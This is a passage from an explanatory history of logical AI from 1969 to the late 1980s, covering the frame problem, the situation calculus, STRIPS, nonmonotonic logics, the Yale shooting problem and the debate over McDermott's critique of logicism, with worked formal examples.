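# Hand-built common-sense knowledge bases, the frame problem and the formalisation of causation

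## 1969 to 1979: the frame problem is found

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about the everyday world, for example that moving an object does not change its colour. Since 1958 researchers in logical AI have tried to write this knowledge down in formal logic, so that a program can answer questions by deduction. The program's store of formal statements is its knowledge base, and the statements it takes as given are its axioms.

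To plan, a program has to predict what the world would be like after a series of actions. In 1969 John McCarthy of Stanford and Patrick Hayes of Edinburgh published a way of doing this in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some". Researchers still use their notation, the situation calculus. In the same paper, while working through a small example about a telephone call, McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem, which researchers in logical AI spent much of the next two decades working on.

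### Situations, actions and fluents

A situation, as McCarthy and Hayes defined it, is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one out in full, so the axioms only ever give some facts about it. S0 is the name of the situation at the start. Actions are terms such as paint(A, Blue), and a function, *do*, takes an action and a situation and gives the situation that results. (This is the modern spelling, which Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, uses; McCarthy and Hayes wrote *result* and also named the person acting.) The function can nest. The term

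```
do(move(A, Garden), do(paint(A, Blue), S0))
```

stands for the situation after somebody paints A blue, starting from S0, and then moves it to the garden.

A property whose truth can change from one situation to the next is a fluent, a word that McCarthy borrowed from Isaac Newton, according to Soutchanski. A fluent has the situation as its last argument, so Colour(A, Red, S0) means that A is red at the start. What an action changes goes into an effect axiom. One of the earliest concerned a safe. In the notation of logic, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", → means "if ... then", ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "for some". In the modern spelling, with longer names, the axiom about the safe comes to this:

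```
Fits(key, safe) ∧ At(person, safe, s) ∧ Has(person, key, s)
    → Open(safe, do(unlock(person, safe, key), s))
```

If somebody is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from unlocking it with that key.

The axiom about opening the safe holds even if no one ever opens it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to reason about situations that never occur. A Mr Smith, for example, decides to refuse $250 for his car by considering the situation in which he has accepted it. To check a plan, one writes the whole plan as a single nested term and tries to prove that the goal holds in the situation that term describes. Brachman and Levesque (2005) call this the projection task in *Actions*.

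### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble with an example in which one person gets into conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. They wrote down premises that seemed sufficient. The caller has a telephone and a telephone book. The book lists his friend, who is at home. Anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person at home gets into conversation with that person.

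The conclusion does not follow, because the premises say that the friend is at home and the caller has a telephone only in the situation before the look-up. The dialling takes place in the situation after it, and no premise connects the two. The axioms do not rule out that opening the telephone book makes the telephone disappear or causes the friend to leave the house.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the look-up axiom to state that the friend stays where she is and the caller keeps whatever he has. They thought these additions ad hoc, and they saw that with n actions and m fluents, somebody might have to write mn conditions stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. They called this the frame problem, thinking of frames of reference in physics.

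### Paint it, then move it

A simpler example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, makes it possible to follow every step. An object A is red and stands in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. There are two effect axioms (E1 and E2) and two starting facts:

```
E1   Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))
E2   Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))
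     Colour(A, Red, S0)
     Position(A, House, S0)
```

Let S1 be the situation after the painting and S2 the situation after the move. E1 gives Colour(A, Blue, S1), and E2 gives Position(A, Garden, S2). The axioms do not entail that A is still blue in S2, although anyone would say it is. In a world where everything turns green when somebody moves it, A is blue in S1, but green and in the garden in S2. Both starting facts are true in that world, and so are both effect axioms, since E1 covers only the moment after a painting and E2 covers only position. A conclusion follows in classical logic only if it holds in every world where the premises hold, so this one world is enough to rule out the entailment.

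The obvious remedy is to rule such worlds out with frame axioms, each of which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged:

```
F1   Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(move(x, p), s))
F2   Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, do(paint(x, c), s))
```

Substituting A for x, Blue for c, Garden for p and S1 for s in F1 lets us derive Colour(A, Blue, S2) from Colour(A, Blue, S1), which completes the proof.

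F1 and F2 concern only the object that somebody moves or paints, so a second object in the house needs axioms too. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) illustrates this with blocks. Moving a block normally changes neither its own colour nor the colour or location of any other block, and painting a block changes no block's location and no other block's colour. McCarthy observed that one can write all this down when there are only a few actions and properties.

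The number of frame axioms grows quickly as actions and fluents are added. Since most actions leave most fluents unchanged, M actions and N fluents call for almost MN frame axioms. A model of a modest household might have 20 actions and 50 fluents, which makes 1,000 pairs. If each action changes three fluents, 60 pairs need effect axioms and the other 940 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque put the total at about twice the product, here 2,000, because a true fluent that stays true and a false one that stays false need separate axioms. For example, dropping one vase does not mend a broken one or break an intact one across the room. A knowledge base with 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents would have ten million pairs, nearly all of them for facts like Brachman and Levesque's example that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

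### QA3: planning by proof

Besides being laborious to write, the axioms burdened the program that had to use them, as Cordell Green found at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where he had built a question-answering program called QA3. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) showed how the same program could make plans.

QA3 worked by resolution, a method of proof by contradiction. The program adds the negation of the question to the axioms, then combines statements in pairs, cancelling a formula in one against its negation in the other, until nothing remains but a contradiction. Green's addition was the "answer literal", a tag that travels with the negated question and records what the proof has so far substituted for the unknown. Suppose an object is at place b in situation s1, and that the robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The question is whether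 there is a situation s in which the object is at d. QA3 starts from the statement "either the object is not at d in s, or s is an answer". Resolving this against the axiom for the second push replaces s with "the result of pushing from c to d", and leaves the program to show that the object was at c beforehand. The axiom for the first push takes care of that, leaving the object's being at b, which is a given fact. The tag now holds

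```
push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))
```

which, read from the inside out, is the plan.

The method was general. QA3 solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs from 13 axioms, accepting 25 of the 98 statements it generated. It also wrote a small program to sort a pair of numbers. But Green reported that many ways of axiomatising the puzzle had produced no solution, and that four discs could be much harder than three.

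Robot problems also required frame axioms. A pure theorem prover can treat a condition as true in a situation only if it can prove it. To show that a box by the door is still there after five actions, the program must make five inferences, each with its own frame axiom. It may do this even for plans it later discards. Green wrote that the prover would take a long time to find a solution if it had many conditions to track.

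Green also found that a frame axiom can be false. His robot had no arms and could only push things, so he wrote an axiom stating that pushing one object leaves all the others in place. This is false when the pushed object bumps into another. His solution was to treat the axioms as approximations and have the robot look again after each push and make a new plan from what it saw.

SRI soon dropped the approach. Bertram Raphael, who reported on the robot project to its sponsors, judged the approach "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations". Raphael (1970) explained in *Research and Applications* that the major difficulty was the frame problem.

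### STRIPS: no change by convention

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, replaced QA3. Its designers, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), wrote in *STRIPS* that QA3 mixed the search for a good sequence of actions with the search for proofs about each state, and that it needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged. They called the second drawback the more serious.

Their solution was to take the effects of actions out of the logic. In STRIPS a world model is a set of formulas with no situation argument: Colour(A, Red), Position(A, House). Each action has a precondition, a delete list of formulas that may stop being true, and an add list of formulas that become true. For the painting example the lists might look like this, where the dollar sign, a device from Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, stands for any value:

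| Action | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|
| paint(x, c) | Colour(x, $) | Colour(x, c) |
| move(x, p) | Position(x, $) | Position(x, p) |

Painting A deletes Colour(A, Red) and adds Colour(A, Blue), which leaves Colour(A, Blue) and Position(A, House). Moving A then deletes Position(A, House) and adds Position(A, Garden). Colour(A, Blue) remains in the set because nothing deleted it. For the household of 20 actions and 50 fluents, the lists contain 60 changes and omit the other 940 action-fluent pairs.

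STRIPS still used a theorem prover, but only to check whether an action's precondition or the goal held within a single world model. To search among models, Fikes and Nilsson borrowed a strategy from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program that compares the present state with the goal and picks an action that reduces the difference. In a simulated suite of rooms, STRIPS took 66 seconds of computer time to plan how to push three boxes together and 123 seconds to plan how to go to another room. It took 113 seconds to plan how to turn on a high light switch, and that plan included an unnecessary step in which the robot climbed onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch.

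STRIPS easily solved a simpler version of the three-box task with four actions. Green's program had found no solution to that version, though it had solved an easier one that needed only two actions. The comparison suggests that frame axioms hindered Green's program, but it covers only one problem. STRIPS also had a new search strategy as well as a new treatment of change, so either could have contributed to the difference. Other researchers adopted the STRIPS representation anyway, and Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that work on automatic planning had frequently built on it for many years.

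In the situation calculus, "moving a thing leaves its colour alone" is a formula that someone can dispute, attach a condition to or derive something from. Fikes and Nilsson gave this up in STRIPS, where an object's colour stays the same after a move because of how the program handles its lists. They called this process an "extra-logical mechanism". The theorem prover has no access to it, so it cannot work out when the assumption of no change might fail. It also cannot compare two situations, because it works on one model at a time.

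The assumption also fails if the lists leave out something that an action changes. Suppose the program works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores that fact. Pushing one box away deletes its old position but leaves the stored fact, which is now false. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by dividing formulas into primitive ones, such as positions, and derived ones. Each derived formula included a record of the primitive formulas it came from, and the program stopped relying on it once any of those had been deleted. Somebody still had to decide beforehand which formulas were primitive.

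### Side effects and things that go wrong

The trouble with the boxes is an example of what researchers later called the ramification problem. The problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and the spoon in the cup comes out too. The frame problem concerns what the action doesn't change, such as the position of the teapot on its shelf. A careless solution to one problem makes the other worse, because assuming that nothing else changes leaves the spoon in the cupboard. STRIPS would make this mistake if the spoon's position were a primitive fact and the delete list mentioned only the cup. Several later treatments of the ramification problem used causal laws.

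A third difficulty, the qualification problem, is how to state when an action succeeds without listing everything that could prevent it. After fixing their telephone proof, McCarthy and Hayes listed ways the call might still fail. The page with the number may be missing, or someone may have inked the number out. The caller may be blind. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or the system may be out of order. The friend may have got her telephone too recently to be in the book, or she may suddenly fall ill. Each could be added to the axiom as a condition, but there is always another to think of.

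Logicians can solve the frame problem without solving the qualification and ramification problems. When Soutchanski teaches successor state axioms, a compact solution to the frame problem developed later, he tells students to ignore minor qualifications and to assume that the effect axioms already include every indirect effect. He calls the second assumption a strong one.

### What a general solution would have to do

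McCarthy and Hayes had sketched two possible solutions in 1969, and their remarks on each amount to an early analysis of what a general solution would need. The first was close to what STRIPS became. Fluents would belong to a "frame", and the description of an action would mention only those it changed. The rest would be presumed to stay the same. They modelled this on the assignment statement in programming languages, where location(p) := y gives one variable a new value and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. They also recognised that parts of a situation that vary independently in some circumstances depend on one another in others. A cup and a spoon move separately until somebody puts the spoon in the cup. A general solution therefore has to presume that things stay as they are but also allow one change to bring about another, depending on the circumstances.

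McCarthy and Hayes aimed their second sketch at the qualification problem, though they thought it might handle many frame axioms as well. They proposed an operator, *normally*. If a statement is normally true and consistent with everything else in the knowledge base, the program may conclude that it is probably true. For example, dialling someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, so the program may infer that one will probably follow. If the knowledge base also states that the telephone system is out of order, and that no call gets through when it is, a conversation is inconsistent with the rest and the program may not infer one. Nobody has to list the possible breakdowns in advance. McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless in that form. One obstacle was that no general procedure can test whether a statement is consistent with a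 body of first-order axioms.

The proposal also conflicted with classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. F1, the axiom that moving an object preserves its colour, has an exception when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. In classical logic, the person building the knowledge base must write this and every other exception into F1 from the outset, or the knowledge base will contradict itself when such a case is added. People seem to rely instead on a default, a rule that holds unless there is evidence of an exception. Theirs is the law of inertia, on which a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. The builder would then write only effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque judge a solution by whether it gives a systematic procedure for generating the frame axioms from the effect axioms, preferably in compact form. Adding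 an action would then require adding only its effects, and nobody would leave out a frame axiom by accident.

No one had such a procedure in the early 1970s. *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970) surveyed current approaches but offered no solution, and Raphael asked readers for suggestions. STRIPS had put the law of inertia in the program. Stating it in the logic instead required a logic in which adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Two candidates, default logic and circumscription, appeared in 1980.

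## 1980 to 1987: default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Reasoning with the law of inertia means drawing conclusions from missing information, so it needs a logic in which new information can cancel a conclusion. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy explained why classical logic cannot allow this. A proof from some premises is still a proof when more premises are added, because it doesn't have to use the new ones. The same is true in terms of models, the worlds in which the premises are true. A sentence follows from the premises if it is true in all their models, and an extra premise can only rule some models out, so the sentence is still true in the rest.

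Requiring proof that nothing unusual has happened would not help. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, gave the example of a student who meets his adviser on typical Thursdays. He can sometimes prove that next Thursday is not typical, for instance if the adviser will be out of town all week. He can never prove that it is typical, so he has to assume it is unless he knows of a reason to think otherwise. Some people hoped to avoid a new logic by treating such rules as statements of probability. McCarthy objected that nobody had managed to work out which probabilistic sentences to write down.

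In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published three logics for default reasoning in a single volume, one by Reiter, one by McCarthy, and one by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle.

### Reiter's default logic

Raymond Reiter, then at the University of British Columbia, added a new kind of rule to first-order logic. A default theory consists of ordinary axioms and a set of defaults, each of the form

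```
α : M β / γ
```

This means: if α holds and it is consistent to assume β, conclude γ. Reiter called α the prerequisite and β the justification. For the frame problem he proposed what he called the frame default:

```
R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))
```

If x has property R in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that x still has R after action f, then x still has R after f. This pattern, with a matching one for properties that are false, would replace the 940 frame axioms needed for the household with 20 actions and 50 fluents.

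Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates the idea with a room. Alice is in it and Bob is not, and then Bob enters. With 0 for the time before he enters and 1 for the time after, the theory is:

```
In0(Alice)     ¬In0(Bob)     Enter(Bob)
Enter(x) → In1(x)

In0(x) : M In1(x) / In1(x)
¬In0(x) : M ¬In1(x) / ¬In1(x)
```

The axioms alone prove that Bob is in the room afterwards, but leave open whether Alice is. The first default is supposed to settle that.

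Whether a default applies depends on what one can derive, which in turn depends on which defaults apply. Reiter dealt with this circularity by guessing a set of conclusions, E, and checking it. He kept only the defaults whose justifications are consistent with E and treated them as plain inference rules from prerequisite to conclusion. If the axioms and these rules together yield exactly E, then E is an "extension" of the theory.

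If E contains only what follows from the axioms, Alice still being in the room is consistent with E, so the first default applies and yields In1(Alice). E does not contain In1(Alice), so it is not an extension. If E also contains In1(Alice) and its consequences, the default still applies, and the result matches E. The second default does not apply to Bob, because ¬In1(Bob) contradicts the axioms. This set is the theory's only extension, and in it both people are in the room. If someone adds ¬In1(Alice) to the axioms, perhaps because she climbed out of the window as Bob came in, the first default no longer applies to her and In1(Alice) no longer follows.

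Reiter did not try the frame default on any particular domain. In 1980, Lifschitz writes, one could only say that it looked promising.

McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic added an operator M, meaning "it is consistent that", to the language, so that a default became an ordinary formula, for example "if it is Thursday and it is consistent that there is a meeting, there is a meeting". They too defined the conclusions by guessing a set and requiring that reasoning from the guess yield the same set. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of their paper, they were concerned with routine revision, such as exceptions to general facts, and left aside larger reorganisations of a program's picture of the world.

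### Circumscription

McCarthy's proposal leaves the rules of inference alone and adds an axiom. Its effect is that a chosen predicate, a symbol for a property or relation, applies only to the things it has to apply to. In the version he used for common sense, which he published in 1986, that predicate is Ab, for "abnormal". Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the rule that ripe apples are edible. Worms and rot are exceptions, and others will occur to nobody until they turn up. With an abnormality predicate the rule becomes

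```
Apple(x) ∧ Ripe(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Edible(x)
```

Given only that Apple1 is a ripe apple, this rule allows models in which Apple1 is abnormal and inedible. Circumscription discards them by considering only minimal models, those in which no abnormality could be removed without breaking an axiom. Nothing here has to be abnormal, so Apple1 is normal and therefore edible in every minimal model. Adding the facts that Apple1 is wormy and that wormy things are abnormal makes Apple1 abnormal in every model, so it no longer follows that Apple1 is edible.

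One formula expresses the whole condition. If A stands for the axioms and Z for the other predicates, it is

```
A(Ab, Z) ∧ ¬∃ab ∃z [ A(ab, z) ∧ ab < Ab ]
```

The first part of the formula is the axioms themselves. The second part is true only if no other reading of the predicates, ab and z, keeps the axioms true while making the abnormal things a proper subset of those that Ab picks out. The formula is second-order because it quantifies over predicates as well as things. The other predicates have to be free to vary, because otherwise a model in which Apple1 is edible could never be preferred to one in which it is inedible. The comparison is between sets, so a model with one abnormality is preferred to a model with five only if its one is among the five.

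Circumscription also gave McCarthy an answer to the qualification problem. A boat can take people across a river unless something prevents it, and a builder can list leaks and missing oars but will not think of a fence down the middle of the river. If the program minimises the set of obstacles, it concludes that the boat can cross until it is told of an obstacle, even one the builder never imagined.

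McCarthy wanted a general database of common sense, so it mattered how much an author had to decide case by case. In his earlier work he had specified what to minimise separately for each example. By 1986 he was proposing "simple abnormality theories" (McCarthy 1986, in *Logic in AI*), in which one predicate is minimised, everything else varies, and the conclusions depend only on the facts in the database. He already knew that some examples needed more.

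### When defaults conflict

Default theories can have several extensions, and abnormality theories can have several minimal models. The standard example has two defaults, that Quakers are normally pacifists and that Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. He is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other, depending on which default is applied first.

Reiter thought of a reasoner as choosing one extension and staying inside it until new information forced a change. Hanks and McDermott thought this impractical because no procedure can isolate a single extension, so they counted as conclusions only the sentences that belong to every extension. The matching test for circumscription is truth in every minimal model. The two rules leave Nixon's pacifism undecided by that standard, which McCarthy considered the right answer. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning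 and Default Logics"* (1986), his first reaction to a longer report by Hanks and McDermott, he supposed that the database also contained the rules that Republicans are normally conservative and that Quakers normally affirm rather than swear an oath. The same circumscription would then yield the conclusions that Nixon is conservative and affirms, but would still give no answer on pacifism.

So having more than one minimal model is harmless when the facts leave a question open. Hanks and McDermott found a case that has more than one minimal model even though the facts settle the question.

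### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott complained that by the mid-1980s logicians had studied the technical properties of these logics closely. They said that people working on story understanding or conversation, meanwhile, used default rules informally and hoped that the logic would support their conclusions, but very few had checked that it did. They tested the logics on the law of inertia because researchers had long assumed that the logics would handle it, and because everybody has firm intuitions about the right answers.

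Their story, now known as the Yale shooting problem, has three actions. Fred, as later authors called the victim, is alive at the start. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. With Holds(f, s) for "fluent f is true in situation s", there are four axioms:

```
Y1   Holds(alive, S0)
Y2   Holds(loaded, do(load, s))
Y3   Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(dead, do(shoot, s))
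Y4   Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))
```

Under Y4, McCarthy's form of the law of inertia, a true fluent stays true through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. Under Y3, being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting when the gun is loaded. No axiom makes anything abnormal with respect to waiting. Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after the shot.

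Without circumscription, the axioms entail that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but they do not determine whether either fact persists. Circumscribing Ab should settle this. If we reason forward in time, nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, so he is alive in S1. Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal either, so in S2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Y3 then applies, so the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive, and he is dead in S3.

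One can also work backwards, assuming first that the shot was *not* abnormal with respect to Fred's staying alive. Then, by Y3, the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. But by Y2 it was loaded in S1, and by Y4 a loaded gun stays loaded unless something is abnormal, so the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. All the other assumptions of normality hold, and Fred is alive in S3.

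| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after the shot | dead | alive |
| Abnormalities | Ab(alive, shoot, S2) | Ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

Both models satisfy all four axioms, and both are minimal. To see why, consider the gun in S2. If it is loaded, Y3 forces the abnormality in the left-hand column. If it is not, Y4 forces the one on the right. Every model must therefore contain at least one of the two, and each of these models contains exactly one. Neither set is a subset of the other, so minimising leaves both models standing. (Y3 also makes a shot fired in S1 abnormal, but that is true in every model and nobody fires one.)

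One can prove only what the two columns agree on. Fred is alive and the gun is loaded in S1, and Fred is alive in S2. One can prove only that he is alive or dead in S3.

Counting changes instead of comparing sets of changes would not help. In the version given in the course slides *Actions and Change*, the gun starts out unloaded and each model has two changes. The gun becomes loaded in both, then Fred dies in one and the gun becomes unloaded in the other. McCarthy's retelling includes the rule that firing a gun unloads it. With that rule, a count would favour the wrong model, because the intended model would have three changes and the other would have two.

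### What Hanks and McDermott concluded

Hanks and McDermott expressed the story in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic, and got the same two outcomes as with circumscription. They also replaced the situation calculus with a simplified version of McDermott's temporal logic, and the problem occurred again in all three logics.

Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tried the frame default itself when they tested Reiter's logic. They kept the axioms with Ab and replaced circumscription with the default ": M ¬Ab(x) / ¬Ab(x)". The frame default's reputation suffered anyway, and recovered only after researchers connected default logic with logic programming.

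The result surprised Hanks and McDermott because the known cases of multiple extensions, like Nixon's, came from two rules with opposite conclusions. Here, instances of a single rule, that things are normal, conflict with each other. Assuming that the wait was normal lets one prove that the shot was not, and vice versa. People resolve the conflict by making the earliest assumptions first, so that abnormalities occur as late as possible. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called this chronological minimality. Hanks and McDermott argued that none of the three logics could express it. Circumscription compares sets by whether one contains another, which does not depend on the order of events. Reiter's defaults cannot give one application of a rule precedence over another.

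Shoham and Lifschitz were each already working on a logic that could take time into account. Hanks and McDermott granted that such repairs could get the right answer in this case, but did not think the repairs saved the original idea that one simple, general addition to classical logic would produce the conclusions people draw. Someone now had to work out from the subject matter which conclusions were right and then look for an axiom that yielded them, so the conclusions justified the axiom. Hanks and McDermott wrote that circumscription axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

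In his January 1986 notes McCarthy took the problem seriously but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought different axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects, might work in all three logics. To show that logic was inadequate, he argued, someone would have to find a general property of common-sense reasoning that logical systems lack. That had happened once before, when researchers noticed that common sense is nonmonotonic and that every existing logic was monotonic. McCarthy had the stronger argument on this point. Hanks and McDermott had shown that the most natural axioms fail, but their abstract made the much broader claim that the logics are "inherently incapable" of representing such reasoning. Several treatments that gave the right answer appeared within months.

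McCarthy's own diagnosis went deeper than the order of events. He took it from a blocks example of Lifschitz's. Action a1 is putting block A on block B, and action a2 is putting B on block C. A block cannot move while something is on top of it, so if a1 succeeds, a2 fails:

```
¬ab1 → a1
a1 → ¬a2
¬ab2 → a2
```

One expects the first move to succeed and prevent the second. But there is also a minimal model in which a1 fails for no reason and a2 succeeds. The middle line is logically equivalent to "not both a1 and a2", and when it is written that way, swapping the numbers 1 and 2 leaves the axioms unchanged. No method that uses only the models of these sentences can therefore prefer one action to the other. People know that a1's success would be a *reason* for a2's failure, but the arrow of classical logic does not express that. McCarthy could get the right model by ranking ab1 above ab2, but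 he had no general way to justify the ranking. He thought that ranking earlier actions above later ones would work for some programs, but not for one that has to reason about the past from the present. He concluded that the notation would have to treat a formula differently depending on which side of the arrow it is on, or else represent causality explicitly.

### McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason"

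Until then, McDermott had been a "logicist", one of the researchers who wanted to put what people know into logic. Reichgelt (1987) lists him in that camp with McCarthy, Hayes, Robert Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs. He recanted in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which circulated in 1986 and appeared in the journal *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 with a set of replies.

The logicist programme, as McDermott described it, begins with the premise, accepted by almost everyone in AI, that programs need a lot of knowledge. Logicists add that researchers can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs. McDermott saw that this second claim depends on deduction. Without a program to run, researchers have to judge a set of axioms by what follows from it. That test is informative only if a large share of the conclusions people draw are deductive. If most are not, a set of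 axioms could have all the right theorems and still reveal little about what a program should conclude.

McDermott answered that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup and infers the cause is not deducing it, because other causes would explain the cup equally well. He also argued that people do not prove that their plans will work.

McDermott then went through the defences open to a logicist. One was to extend logic to cover the missing inferences. The nonmonotonic logics were the main attempt, and he cited against them the Yale shooting problem and the fact that no procedure can compute their conclusions in general. Another was to add a metatheory, a second body of axioms about how to use the first. McDermott thought that there was nothing to say about this in general, and that a metatheory powerful enough to bring about any inference would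 simply be a program. He concluded, unhappily, that one has to start programming straight away. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes that someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, was reminded of the ex-Communist who hates Communism more than any conservative does, but allowed that McDermott was too reasonable for that.

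### The replies

Few of McDermott's critics insisted that most thinking is deduction, and Doyle, his former co-author, conceded that it is not. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that reasoning is an activity, and that an agent chooses its next inference as it chooses any other action. Most of the conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are useless, and the beliefs alone do not determine which are worth drawing. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be clever or stupid, depending on what they want. Doyle thought researchers could still write down knowledge before implementing it, instead of only writing programs, provided they also wrote down the agent's preferences and plans. A default, for instance, is a preference for making a certain assumption, and defaults of this kind are computable. If Doyle is right, writing down knowledge first,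 which was the half of logicism McDermott most regretted losing, does not depend on deduction.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unpublished note in McCarthy's files, disputes McDermott's way of putting the question. It argues that the question should be which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, regardless of how people make them. A person who has never studied geometry concludes that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles by picturing it, yet the conclusion is also a theorem. Similarly, concluding that a program in the language ALGOL tests for prime numbers became a deduction only after somebody gave ALGOL a formal semantics. In both cases, it took years of slow foundational work to make the inference deductive, and the note predicts the same for everyday physics. This is a good answer to McDermott's examples, but its worth depends on someone actually formalising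 reasoning about everyday objects such as cups and keys, as Euclid did for triangles.

Nilsson, who had helped to replace theorem proving with STRIPS in 1970, now defended the logical approach. He wrote that logicists regard sound inference as one important component of reasoning among others, and that some apparent leaps turn into deductions once there is enough background knowledge. Seeing one green emerald and concluding that all emeralds are green looks like a guess. But suppose the knowledge base already contains two general facts:

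```
∃y ∀x [ Emerald(x) → Colour(x, y) ]
Colour(x, y) ∧ Colour(x, z) → y = z
```

If all emeralds share a colour, and a thing has only one colour, then a single green emerald is enough to deduce that every emerald is green. The example shows that whether a conclusion is a guess or a deduction depends on what one already knows. But somebody still has to find out that emeralds share a colour, and people generally learn such things by looking at several emeralds.

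Nilsson's second argument compared logic with science. He argued that no finite set of sentences captures the world exactly. A car will start if there is fuel in the tank and someone turns the key, but not if there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. Physical theories are also incomplete and eventually turn out to be false, but they are useful in the meantime. Nilsson wrote that anyone who thinks logical languages are inadequate for this reason should also doubt the languages of science. This answers the complaint that axioms always leave something out, but it does not answer McDermott's main complaint, which was about how people get from the axioms to their conclusions. Nilsson also disagreed with McDermott about metatheory. He thought that there are general things to say about how to use knowledge, whatever the problem, and cited Douglas Lenat's work for examples.

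The logicists' strongest argument was probably that the alternatives were weak. Moore had argued in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982) that only systems based on logic had so far dealt with incomplete knowledge of a situation. Nilsson explains that some of the other languages AI researchers used could not express that a box is either blue or green without settling which, or that something is not the case without specifying what is. Some could not express that at least one box is green without naming it. In the unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy bet that anyone who devised a new formalism that could express and communicate general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

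Bobrow and Stefik, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, criticised McDermott from the other side, arguing that he had not gone far enough. One of his examples was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which depends on geometry, how wire bends and the usual sizes of keys. In their view, McDermott still wanted to express all these facts in one language and have deduction combine them. They argued that deduction can only show that a step is sound, and that a system needs search methods built around particular kinds of knowledge to help choose and compare possible steps. They rejected McDermott's gloomy view of programming because they thought a good programmer could find principled and general ways of controlling a search. They also rejected the idea of writing the knowledge down first, since experts leave a great deal out and a builder discovers what is missing by running the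 program and comparing it with the expert. They thought logic should return to its original purpose of laying out the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion so that people can inspect them.

McCarthy agreed with McDermott that the logicists had achieved little so far. He admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know independently of how that knowledge is used, and that even the formalisations of toy worlds had serious unsolved problems. The most ambitious attempt to formalise everyday knowledge was Hayes's naive physics, which McCarthy believed was on the wrong track. He expected that an adequate formalism would take years of work and "probably require a touch of genius".

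## 1978 to 1994: how naive physics and Cyc encode everyday concepts

Hayes thought logical AI was making little progress because its examples were too small. In his "Naive Physics Manifesto", which circulated in 1978 and appeared in print in 1979, he proposed to formalise everything ordinary people know about the physical world before writing any programs. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, also covered people, institutions and beliefs, and its team built the program and the knowledge base together. Hayes and Lenat both expected common sense to become tractable only once somebody had written down a great deal of it.

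### Hayes's naive physics

Hayes wanted a single formal theory that covered the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail. He also wanted it to be dense, with many facts for each concept, because a symbol gets its meaning only from the axioms. If the only axiom about cups is that they are containers, the symbol Cup could also refer to buckets or suitcases. Further axioms rule out more of these unintended readings by connecting cups with handles, drinking and breaking. McCarthy commented on the proposal in 1978 and doubted that density was the right test, because there is no well-defined way to count facts.

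Hayes put off writing programs because people who build one make compromises to get it to run in a reasonable time, and once it runs they tend to believe that its representation of the world must be more or less right. He used first-order logic as a neutral way of describing what people know, and left open how a program would store or use that knowledge. In 1987 McDermott criticised this separation between describing knowledge and deciding how a program would use it.

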